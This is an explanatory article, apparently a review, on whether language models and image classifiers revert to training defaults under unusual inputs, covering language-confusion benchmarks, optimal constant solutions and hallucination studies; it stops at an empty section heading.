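# When language models fall back on the dominant behaviour of their training

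## What it means for a model to fall back on a default

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes respond to an unusual request as they would to a more common one. For example, a user may write in Korean and get a reply in English. Or a developer may give the assistant a character to play, and partway through the conversation it goes back to responding as the ordinary helpful assistant.

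*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested a dozen models with prompts in 15 languages, using language-identification software to check each reply line by line. Llama 3 70B Instruct, an assistant that Meta released in 2024, kept to the user's language for every English prompt but for none of the Korean prompts, which it tended to answer in English. The researchers call this kind of unrequested switch language confusion. Llama 3.1, the next version, answered every Korean prompt in Korean, so the flaw was specific to particular models and could be fixed.

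A broader claim, based on cases like this one, is that training leaves a model with default behaviour, and that when something pushes the model away from the conditions of its training (a strange input, a very long conversation, direct interference with its internal workings), its output moves toward whatever was most common in training. If this is right, a developer could partly predict how a customised model will fail by running it without any special instructions and noting what it does. Otherwise, lapsing into English and losing an assigned character are separate faults that happen to resemble each other, and each needs its own remedy.

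### Where defaults come from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which, after "the quick brown", "fox" has a probability of 37%, "dog" 21%, "cube" 16%, the Chinese word for fox 14% and "after" 13%. About one time in seven, the software would pick the Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, and the model would base all its later predictions on text that includes it.

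The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web and, for most well-known models, much of it in English. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to be helpful. In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. This turns it into the default assistant, the helpful character that users meet when nobody has assigned another one.

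Users and developers then steer the finished model with a prompt, the text it receives. A developer who deploys the model usually puts a system prompt before the conversation. This contains standing instructions, such as "reply only in Thai", or describes a persona, a character for the model to speak as. Default behaviour is what the model does when the prompt contains no request for anything else. Reversion is a move from the requested behaviour to the default as conditions become more unusual.

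The natural reference point for "unusual" is the training distribution, which is the range of inputs and outputs in the training data and their relative frequencies. Anything rare or absent there is off distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that is probably rare in training text and that some models can get wrong. But *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to find an input that is certainly new to a model trained on a large part of the web. In practice, "off distribution" is a matter of degree, and outsiders often have to guess the degree because most developers do not publish their training data.

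### Three majorities

The phrase "most common in training" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can refer to three different majorities. The pretraining majority is the output that was most frequent in the pretraining text. The post-training majority is the output that later training reinforced most. The context majority is the pattern that dominates the current conversation, regardless of how often it occurred in training.

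Llama 3 shows why the distinction matters. Its base version, which had the same pretraining as the assistant, answered Korean prompts in Korean 98.8% of the time, so the English in its pretraining text was not enough by itself to make it reply in English. Post-training made English the default, which Marchisio and colleagues attribute to instruction data centred on English.

When a prompt mixes languages, models can reply in a language that is the majority in neither their pretraining data nor the prompt. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, tested models on such prompts. One asked in English why people do a warm-up set before the main exercise, with only the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. Native speakers of both languages had agreed that questions like this call for an English reply. English is also the majority language in most models' pretraining data, and most of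 the letters in that question are English. Yet GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 24% of such prompts and Gemini 3 Pro to 22%, with most of their replies in Korean.

Oh and colleagues found that post-training for helpfulness shifted replies toward Korean when they compared base models from the Qwen and OLMo families with their post-trained versions. (They could not test this for GPT-5.1 or Gemini, whose base versions are not public.) Models were also more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's final word, which is Korean in the warm-up question, and they replied in Korean more often when more of the prompt was in Korean script. Inability explains little of this, since every model did almost perfectly when the prompt specified which language to use.

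A prediction that these models "fall back on English" would have been wrong about three times in four. Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language examples in the training data may mostly have non-English replies, which would make Korean the training default for prompts of that type. This may well be true, but if anyone can redefine the default for each type of prompt after seeing the output, the claim that models fall back on it is consistent with any result and can't predict one.

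When a model seems to follow what is most common in the conversation, it may sometimes be following only the latest message. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that reveal a user's background indirectly, for instance an English speaker with limited Korean, and end with a question that mixes the two languages. When Korean supplied the grammar of that question, EXAONE 3.5 gave this user a mainly English reply only 2% of the time. The latest message outweighed nearly everything the earlier conversation had shown about the person.

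### The odds of getting what one asked for

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a compact way to describe the contest between a default and an instruction. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of evidence

The prior odds are the odds of an output before the specific evidence in the prompt is taken into account. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely this prompt would be if the requested output were the right continuation than if the default were. The posterior odds describe what the model does given that evidence.

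Suppose a model with no language instruction favours English over Thai by 99 to 1, so the prior odds of Thai are 1 to 99. If a system prompt asks for Thai and that instruction multiplies the odds by 1,000, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 99, or roughly 10 to 1, and the model replies in Thai about 91% of the time. If the instruction multiplies the odds by only 50, perhaps because it is vague or buried under pages of English, the posterior odds are 50 to 99 and the share of Thai replies drops to about 34%. If it multiplies them by 1, it has no effect, and the share stays at 1%.

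As that last case shows, unusual conditions can push the output toward the prior just by weakening the evidence against the default, without strengthening the default itself. In image classifiers, the counterpart of the prior is the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the model had to ignore its input. The formula also explains how the same instruction can work on one model and fail on another. Against a default of 999 to 1, the instruction worth 1,000 to 1 yields Thai only about half the time.

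Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to real models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would, and they combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

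log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent makes each further example count for a little less than the one before. Predictions and behaviour correlated at 0.98 on data not used for the fitting. The fit covers only choices between two options and describes averages better than individual answers. It fails when steering becomes very strong, which is where the claim about reversion most needs evidence.

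Other measurements fit the formula less well. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models of up to about 14 billion parameters. It used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" should shift the odds between Jane Austen and Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. The shifts were mostly in the right direction, and larger models were more consistent, but all the models shifted too little, covering between about 0.30 and 0.48 of the implied distance on a logarithmic scale. If the Thai instruction were discounted in the same way, its nominal 1,000 to 1 would act like something between 8 to 1 and 28 to 1, and the model would reply in Thai between 7% and 22% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since inferring a favourite author is quite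 different from following an instruction as an assistant, but they show how much a default can gain just from a model updating too little.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A Bayesian forecaster learns nothing new from data it generates from its own predictions, so adding that data should, on average, leave its predictions unchanged. In some settings, the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted as the generated sequences grew longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating also moved away from the Bayesian ideal as strategic games went on. The odds formula is therefore least reliable for long conversations.

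The odds formula is best read as a description of what a model does under competing pressures. Even a perfect fit would not show how the model does it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, point out that different internal beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model may act like a Bayesian without doing Bayesian computation. They examined a model that its developers had trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian flight adviser. It matched the adviser's recommendations 84% of the time, but the agreement weakened as the tests moved from its choices to the computations behind them.

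### A test for each case

A failure counts as reversion only if it survives four questions.

1. Did anyone measure the default independently, without the instruction or input in dispute?
2. Did the output move toward that default, and not just away from what the user wanted?
3. Did it move further as the push grew stronger?
4. Can something else explain the result: copying from the context, breakdown into repetition, or the plain difficulty of the task?

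Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measure a model's default independently in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. They asked Llama 3 8B to decode words in which every letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet. To find the default, they had the model guess the answer before it received the coded word and recorded the probabilities of its guesses. After receiving the coded word, the model could spell out the letters of "infidel" correctly and then write "infield".

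The same paper separates the effect of a default from the difficulty of the task. When asked to count a row of identical letters, Llama 3 did well if the answer was a multiple of ten and scored zero on most other lengths. Forty letters are no easier to count than forty-one, but people write "40" more often. For comparison, the paper used tasks in which every correct answer is a rare string, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, so that no familiar answer competes with the right one. Further training on the task itself helped much less with these than with counting and decoding, which suggests that the model was already able to count and decode but the default interfered.

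Researchers can most easily control how hard they push a model when it is small and its training data is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a model from scratch on children's stories free of typing errors, then misspelled a chosen percentage of the words. With commercial models, researchers usually have to use a rougher scale, such as conversation length or steering strength.

Copying from the context is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it often predicts the same output as a training default. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually reason in English even when the question is in German. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) reports that they sometimes then answer "green" where the task requires "grün". This could be a training default, but it could equally be context anchoring, in which the model continues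 the pattern already in its context, here its own English reasoning. An experimenter could tell the two apart by supplying the reasoning in German or a third language and seeing whether the answer switches to that language.

Breakdown differs from falling back on a default. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models to list 25 colours of the Olympic rings, which have only five. Small models ran out of facts and repeated themselves, while larger ones made up more colours. Within a single long answer, even the best models tended to go from inventing answers to rewording them, and then to repeating them verbatim. In such a loop, the model copies its own recent output, so the repeated line need not have been common in training. Invented answers are harder to classify, because a plausible falsehood may or may not be the answer most familiar from training.

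On most of these questions, Llama 3's English replies look like a fallback to a default. The users wrote in Korean, so the model could not have copied English from their prompts, and the base version replied in Korean, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. English was also the language that post-training had favoured. Marchisio and colleagues did not make the Korean prompts progressively stranger to see whether English replies became more common, and because Llama 3 never replied in Korean, no increase was possible. The case shows a default strong enough to override the user's own language, which is a narrower finding than reversion under pressure.

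## Classifiers and language models facing unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, are well suited to testing whether a network reverts to the dominant behaviour of its training as inputs become less familiar. An experimenter can blur a picture, rotate it or add noise by any chosen amount, and can calculate in advance from the training labels what the network should output if the input carried no useful information.

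Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, used eight datasets to test how neural networks respond to inputs unlike their training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to drift toward one fixed value. This value was usually close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss if the input is ignored. The result differed from the usual view at the time, that networks behave erratically on such inputs and are often confidently wrong.

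### The best output without seeing the input

Training adjusts a network to make its average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how bad an output is given the correct label. The optimal constant solution, the best single output for a network that ignores its input, is then:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the loss function. The formula does not include the inputs, so the solution depends only on the labels and the loss function.

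Suppose that 70% of the training pictures show dogs, 20% cats and 10% horses. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The best constant output under this loss matches the label frequencies. Giving dogs 100% would make the loss infinite whenever the picture showed a cat. If the software picks the most probable class, it will pick "dog" for every picture the network can't recognize. This is what people usually mean when they say that a model falls back on the most common answer.

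With ten classes of equal size, the best constant output is 10% for each, so the network has no majority class to fall back on. On unfamiliar inputs, its output moves toward these equal probabilities, and small remaining differences determine which class gets the highest probability.

In the third example, Kang and colleagues tested software that earned +1 for naming the right class of a picture, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option, using squared error as the loss, and the software chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, any particular class is right one time in ten, so naming it earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that ignored its input would therefore predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the software would always abstain. Yet abstaining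 was never the best choice for a training picture, because each one had a correct class worth +1.

The fallback also depends on how the penalties compare with the label frequencies. If the largest class makes up a share p of the training pictures, always guessing it scores p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, which is above zero only if p is above 80%. The software would abstain with 70% dogs and guess "dog" with 90%.

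When the labels are numbers and the loss is squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average label, which may never have occurred in training. A network that learned to estimate ages from equal numbers of ten-year-olds and seventy-year-olds would fall back on 40. Reverting to the most common training label is therefore only a special case, even for simple networks. In general, the fallback is the constant output with the lowest average loss in training, and a developer can change it by changing the loss function.

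### How close the outputs came

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a second, simple model to tell them from the training inputs. Their out-of-distribution score is the average probability that this model gave to the correct answer, "test". A score of 0.5 means it could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always could. They also measured how far the main network's outputs were from the optimal constant solution. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, for networks that output probabilities, and the squared difference for the reward predictors.

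The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and blurred faces. Across these, inputs with higher scores tended to produce outputs closer to the optimal constant solution, and the trend held for three different loss functions.

Networks trained with one of those losses output an estimate together with a margin of error. On unfamiliar inputs, the margin grew toward the wide spread of the training labels as a whole. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make all of a network's output numbers smaller. In an ordinary classifier, that would also look like growing uncertainty, but here it would have made the margin shrink.

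The evidence for text is thinner, coming from one dataset of Amazon reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model used as a classifier. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews from new users that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may partly explain why the model's outputs were close to the optimal constant solution.

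Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. A test set containing only one kind of training picture would score as highly unfamiliar because it would be easy to tell from the full training set, even though the network would handle it well.

The abstention experiment showed most clearly that the loss function matters. On four datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because nothing in cross-entropy training encouraged abstention. The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictors did increasingly better than the classifiers as the pictures moved away from the training data.

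### Why the input stops mattering

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function. Layer i computes σ(Wᵢφᵢ(x) + bᵢ), where φᵢ(x) is the list of features that input x produces at that layer. The weights Wᵢ and the bias bᵢ are fixed after training, so only the term Wᵢφᵢ(x) depends on the input.

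Kang and colleagues explain the drift toward a constant as follows.

1. Training leaves each weight matrix responding strongly to only a few directions among the many in which features could vary. The features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions.
2. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights gives a smaller result.
3. The loss of strength builds up from layer to layer. If each of four layers passed on 60% of the signal, for instance, only 13% would be left at the end.
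4. In the last layers the biases dominate, and the output is close to what the network would compute from features of zero.
5. That bias-only output is close to the optimal constant solution.

They checked these steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and a larger one that classifies photographs. In both, the weighted features in the later layers shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A much larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection showed the same pattern.

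The last step is the least obvious, because training does not explicitly require the biases to encode the best answer that ignores the input. Kang and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single bias at the end. They proved that the bias becomes proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the optimal constant solution only if these examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

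In the odds formula, the evidence from the input has faded to a factor of about 1, so the odds stay close to the prior odds. In this case, researchers have also looked inside the network and found the constants that act as the prior.

### When networks do something else

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small, calculated changes meant to mislead a network. Altered digits scored as more unfamiliar than ordinary ones, but the network's outputs for them moved away from the optimal constant solution. The network's features for these digits were larger than normal, probably because the changes lined them up with its weights.

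The second exception is a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant, but adding impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, moved them away. The estimated ages rose with the noise, and the researchers suspect that the network mistook the rough texture for wrinkles. Distance from the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will revert to the constant, because an unfamiliar input can still contain much of what the network learned to respond to.

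Networks can also fail without approaching any constant. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The optimal constant solution here is 3, the average of x² over the training range. A ReLU network, a common type whose output is made of straight-line pieces, instead extends its last piece indefinitely. Since x² has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, the network predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36. A network with GELU units, a smoother type common in language models, output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

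Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and attribute the difference to the type of network. Probabilities can't exceed 1, many modern networks include normalisation steps that bound their features, and inputs with many dimensions have more ways to miss the directions that the weights respond to. None of these limits applies to a network that takes one number and outputs another.

The earlier results suggest that the number of input dimensions matters most. Kang and colleagues found that features shrank in networks with and without normalisation, and some of the networks that reverted were estimating quantities with no upper limit. Reversion is plausible in language models because they take high-dimensional inputs and produce probabilities. However, the digit classifier fooled by the altered pictures did the same, so these properties do not guarantee reversion.

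It is also unclear how unfamiliar an input must be before a model falls back on its dominant behaviour. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that read a table of labelled rows and predict labels for new rows. They built an alarm for harmful changes in the data, based on the idea that the model becomes less certain of its predictions on rows unlike those it was shown. Their proof that the alarm works covers only extreme changes, and its main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although the effect it relies on still appeared in nine of them. A result that holds in theory for inputs very far from the training data may be only a tendency for the inputs users encounter.

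### What a language model has learned to do when it doesn't know

The optimal constant solution does not carry over directly to language models. For a model that predicts the next token, the best constant output would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text. A model that fell back to this would produce a jumble of commas and common words. In practice, a language model asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet names a town, so it is still using the form of the question, even if it cannot use the poet's name.

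Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a version of the idea that fits this behaviour. Fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) usually includes some questions that the model learned nothing about in pretraining. The model can't reduce its loss on these by recalling the answers, but it can by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The researchers call the resulting answer an intelligent "blind guess". It has the same formula as the optimal constant solution, but averages over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They predicted that after training, the model would also give this blind guess to other unfamiliar questions.

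To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. In each set of comparisons, they varied how training treated the unfamiliar examples. They judged a question's familiarity by how well the pretrained model could already answer it. For trivia, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

| What they trained | Treatment of unfamiliar training examples | Tendency on unfamiliar test questions |
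|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | Labels spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Equal probability for all four letters |
| Multiple-choice answers | Labels half B and half C | About half B and half C |
| Trivia answers | Correct answers as labels | Wrong answers |
| Trivia answers | "I don't know" as the label | "I don't know" |
| Answers to both, by reinforcement learning | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | Guessing |
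| Answers to both, by reinforcement learning | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Abstaining |
| A model that rates answers | Only correct answers | High ratings |
| A model that rates answers | Only incorrect answers | Low ratings |

The second row helps distinguish whether the model falls back on the label proportions of the whole training set or on those of the unfamiliar examples alone, two explanations that usually lead to the same prediction. In that run, the familiar examples had labels spread evenly over the four letters. If half of all the examples had been unfamiliar, the whole training set would have contained 37.5% B, 37.5% C and 12.5% each of A and D. A model falling back on the whole set would have matched those proportions. Instead, the model's probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C, the proportions among the unfamiliar examples alone.

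In a further trivia run, Kang and colleagues kept the same share of "I don't know" labels but no longer reserved them for unfamiliar questions. The resulting model did not adjust its answers to how familiar a question was. Since the share of labels was unchanged, the earlier result depended on which questions carried them.

This complicates the plan to discover a model's default by running it without special instructions. A developer who asks ordinary questions will learn how the model handles familiar material. Its fallback for unfamiliar material may be quite different, and the developer would have to ask unfamiliar questions to discover it.

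The reinforcement-learning runs follow the same arithmetic as the image classifier that abstained. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly argues that most public tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

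Kang and colleagues also used the finding to reduce made-up claims in longer texts. Reinforcement learning on long answers usually uses a reward model, a second model that rates each answer. A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar topics, and it does the most harm when it rates false claims highly. The researchers trained theirs on answers written by the same pretrained model it was built from. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learned to give low ratings on those topics. With this method, 64% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% with plain fine-tuning. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

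For example, when asked about the old television show *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog and his owner. The other model gave a better fallback answer, writing only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that a language model's fallback depends on identifiable training examples, because changing those examples changed the fallback. However, the researchers used only one fairly small model and trained it for narrow tasks. They also counted a question as unfamiliar whenever the pretrained model got it wrong, even if the question was simply hard.

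### Errors that are not blind guesses

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model wrong about things it used to know, an effect that is easy to confuse with the first. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on a mixture of known and unknown facts. In their main example, accuracy on other facts the model had known before fine-tuning fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy held steady when they left out the unknown facts.

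One possible explanation is that the model picks up a general habit of answering without knowledge. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds train a model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so a general habit should reduce accuracy equally in both cases. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the codes.

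The researchers conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece as well. Fine-tuning causes this error by moving the model toward something it learned recently, not by returning it to a default. The finding does not contradict the blind-guess result, which concerns questions the model could not answer in the first place.

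*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to a possible link with reversion. As the share of unknown facts in the training data rose, the model's drop in accuracy correlated with its attention to the key entities in the question, meaning how heavily it drew on those words. A model that drew less on the name in a question would have less evidence against its usual answer, but the correlation doesn't show that this happened.

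Models also give wrong answers when they have the necessary knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, and added a fact to each description that ruled out one of the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists.

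All eight model settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply fell back on the more common name. Hu and colleagues measured fame from Wikipedia page views, article length and links, which are only rough stand-ins for frequency in training text. They suspect that the errors come from more specific associations, such as the one between a person and a prize, but could not check this without access to the training data.

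### From repetition to invention

Ivgi and colleagues asked models for 25 colours of the Olympic rings. They treat three familiar faults as behaviours that models fall back on when they lack knowledge. In repetition, the model copies an earlier stretch of its output word for word. In degenerate text, it rephrases earlier statements or keeps filling in the same pattern with small changes. In hallucination, it makes a new claim that is plausible but false. They found that as models became stronger, they shifted from repetition through degenerate text toward hallucination.

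The clearest evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Ivgi and colleagues asked these models for lists of works by people who do not exist, such as manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". Invented titles made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of the answers from larger ones. The larger models repeated themselves less, and none of the models declined to answer.

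Training a model for longer had the same effect as making it larger. An early version of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on only a few billion tokens, mostly repeated itself. Later versions gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, usually shifted models in the same direction. Llama 3 70B was an exception, since its tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject.

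The pattern remained even when the researchers removed the number 25 from the requests, which had demanded more items than existed. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and the number of invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Choosing tokens more randomly also reduced repetition, but led to more inventions and fewer correct answers.

This pattern is regular, but it gives only limited support to the idea that models revert to their training. Ivgi and colleagues looked for passages copied word for word from the training data and found none. The repetitions drew on the current context, and the inventions were new. The models kept the form of a suitable answer from training, much as in the blind guess.

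The ordering is also partly out of date, because Ivgi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024, many of which had little or no training in declining to answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They built over 60,000 nonexistent terms and names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and checked that none appeared in a very large collection of text. They then tested 23 models on these terms and names and counted every response in which a model did not abstain.

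Results depended heavily on the developer. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain 7.3% of the time, while Gemma 3 12B, a Google model of similar size, failed 73.3% of the time. Size had no consistent effect. When asked what an invented term meant, Llama 3 models failed more often at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion (51% against 26%). The failure rate for Qwen 3 models fell from 23% at the smallest size to 8% at 14 billion parameters, then rose to 14% at 32 billion.

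Differences this large between similar models suggest that post-training now determines whether a model invents or abstains, as we would expect from the blind-guess experiments. Jung and Gonen did not vary the training, so they could not test this directly. Some of the apparent caution is also indiscriminate, since several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, abstained more often on well-known concepts too.

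The wording of the question also had a strong effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. The second question presupposes that the term is real, and the model often accepted that premise. Calling this a training default would require showing that the model also treats such terms as real without the hint, which it mostly does not.

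The answers closest to reversion in these tests are those that replace an unfamiliar subject with a similar, familiar one. Asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation", a model may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death, without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen placed such answers outside their framework, so their figures do not measure how common these answers are.

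## Replies in the wrong language

The language of a reply is easier to check than its truth, because software can identify it automatically. When a model fails, the language also shows what it fell back on. A model that should have written in Thai might write in English, the most common language in most training text, or in Chinese, and the two results would need different explanations.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

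The results for Llama 3 given earlier come from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024. It has two settings. In the monolingual setting (2,600 prompts), the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting (4,500 prompts), the user writes in English but asks for a reply in another language, for example with "Respond in French". Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark does not cover users who change language partway through a conversation.

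The language-identification software skips lines of four words or fewer. Each model gets two scores:

line-level pass rate = |R \ E_L| / |R|

word-level pass rate = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

R is the set of all replies, E_L is the set of replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W is the set of replies with a stray foreign word. The backslash means "without", and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If 20 of 100 replies contain a wrong line and 8 of the remaining 80 contain a stray word, the line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 90%.

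The word-level score can be misleading. A model that answered 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in clean Arabic would score 100%, because the formula leaves out the 99 English replies. In replies that should be in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Chinese, the software also checks only for English words. It would miss words from any other wrong language, so it cannot show that English is the most frequent one. The line-level score does not have this second limitation.

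The table gives line-level pass rates, in percent, for two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant.

| Language of the reply | Llama 3, monolingual | Llama 3.1, monolingual | Llama 3, cross-lingual | Llama 3.1, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 98.5 | – | – |
| Spanish | 98.3 | 99.0 | 61.1 | 90.4 |
| French | 88.7 | 100.0 | 53.1 | 90.5 |
| Russian | 77.0 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 76.5 |
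| German | 31.0 | 100.0 | 34.7 | 87.5 |
| Hindi | 23.0 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 95.6 |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 99.0 | 4.3 | 69.9 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 51.5 |
| Average of all tested | 46.0 | 99.0 | 30.3 | 81.4 |

When Llama 3 replied in the wrong language, it usually replied in English. It kept to Russian far more often than to German, although German is much closer to English and is also well represented on the web. Neither the amount of text in a language nor its distance from English fully predicts which languages a model will fail to keep to.

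### Training as cause and cure

The base version of Llama 3 passed 94.8% of the time on the monolingual prompts, so the model lost the ability to stay in the user's language, or at least stopped using it, during post-training. Llama 3.1 passed 99.0% of the time, which shows that a post-trained assistant can avoid this fault. However, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 may differ in more than their post-training, so the comparison does not show what fixed it.

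Marchisio and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the base version of Command R, a model from their own company, Cohere. They trained copies of it on different sets of instructions and sample answers. The base model passed 86.2% of the time in the monolingual setting. After training on English examples alone, it passed 77.8%, and a further round of English-only training on preferred answers lowered this to 74.3%. When 10% of the examples in the first round were in other languages, the pass rate rose to 98.3%.

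This is good evidence that the language of post-training data can both cause and fix the problem, because the starting model was the same each time. The language of the data may not fully explain Llama 3's result, though, since English-only training lowered Command R's score by about 12 percentage points, while Llama 3's fell by almost 49.

The same English-only training improved results in the cross-lingual setting. The base model, which often did not follow instructions at all, passed only 1.1% of the time there. Training on English examples alone raised this to 78.3%, about the same as the mixed set's 78.2%. English training thus taught the model to obey "Reply in French" but made it less likely to answer a French question in French.

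More demanding prompts also led to more failures. In the cross-lingual setting, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 97.6% of the time on ordinary user requests and 82.1% on complex ones. Llama 3.1 fell from 91.0% to 67.7%. Prompt length had no clear effect within the complex set. The drop on complex requests resembles a return to the dominant language as tasks get harder, but these prompts were written in English and asked for replies in another language, so the models could also have been continuing in the language of the prompt.

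### Current models at work

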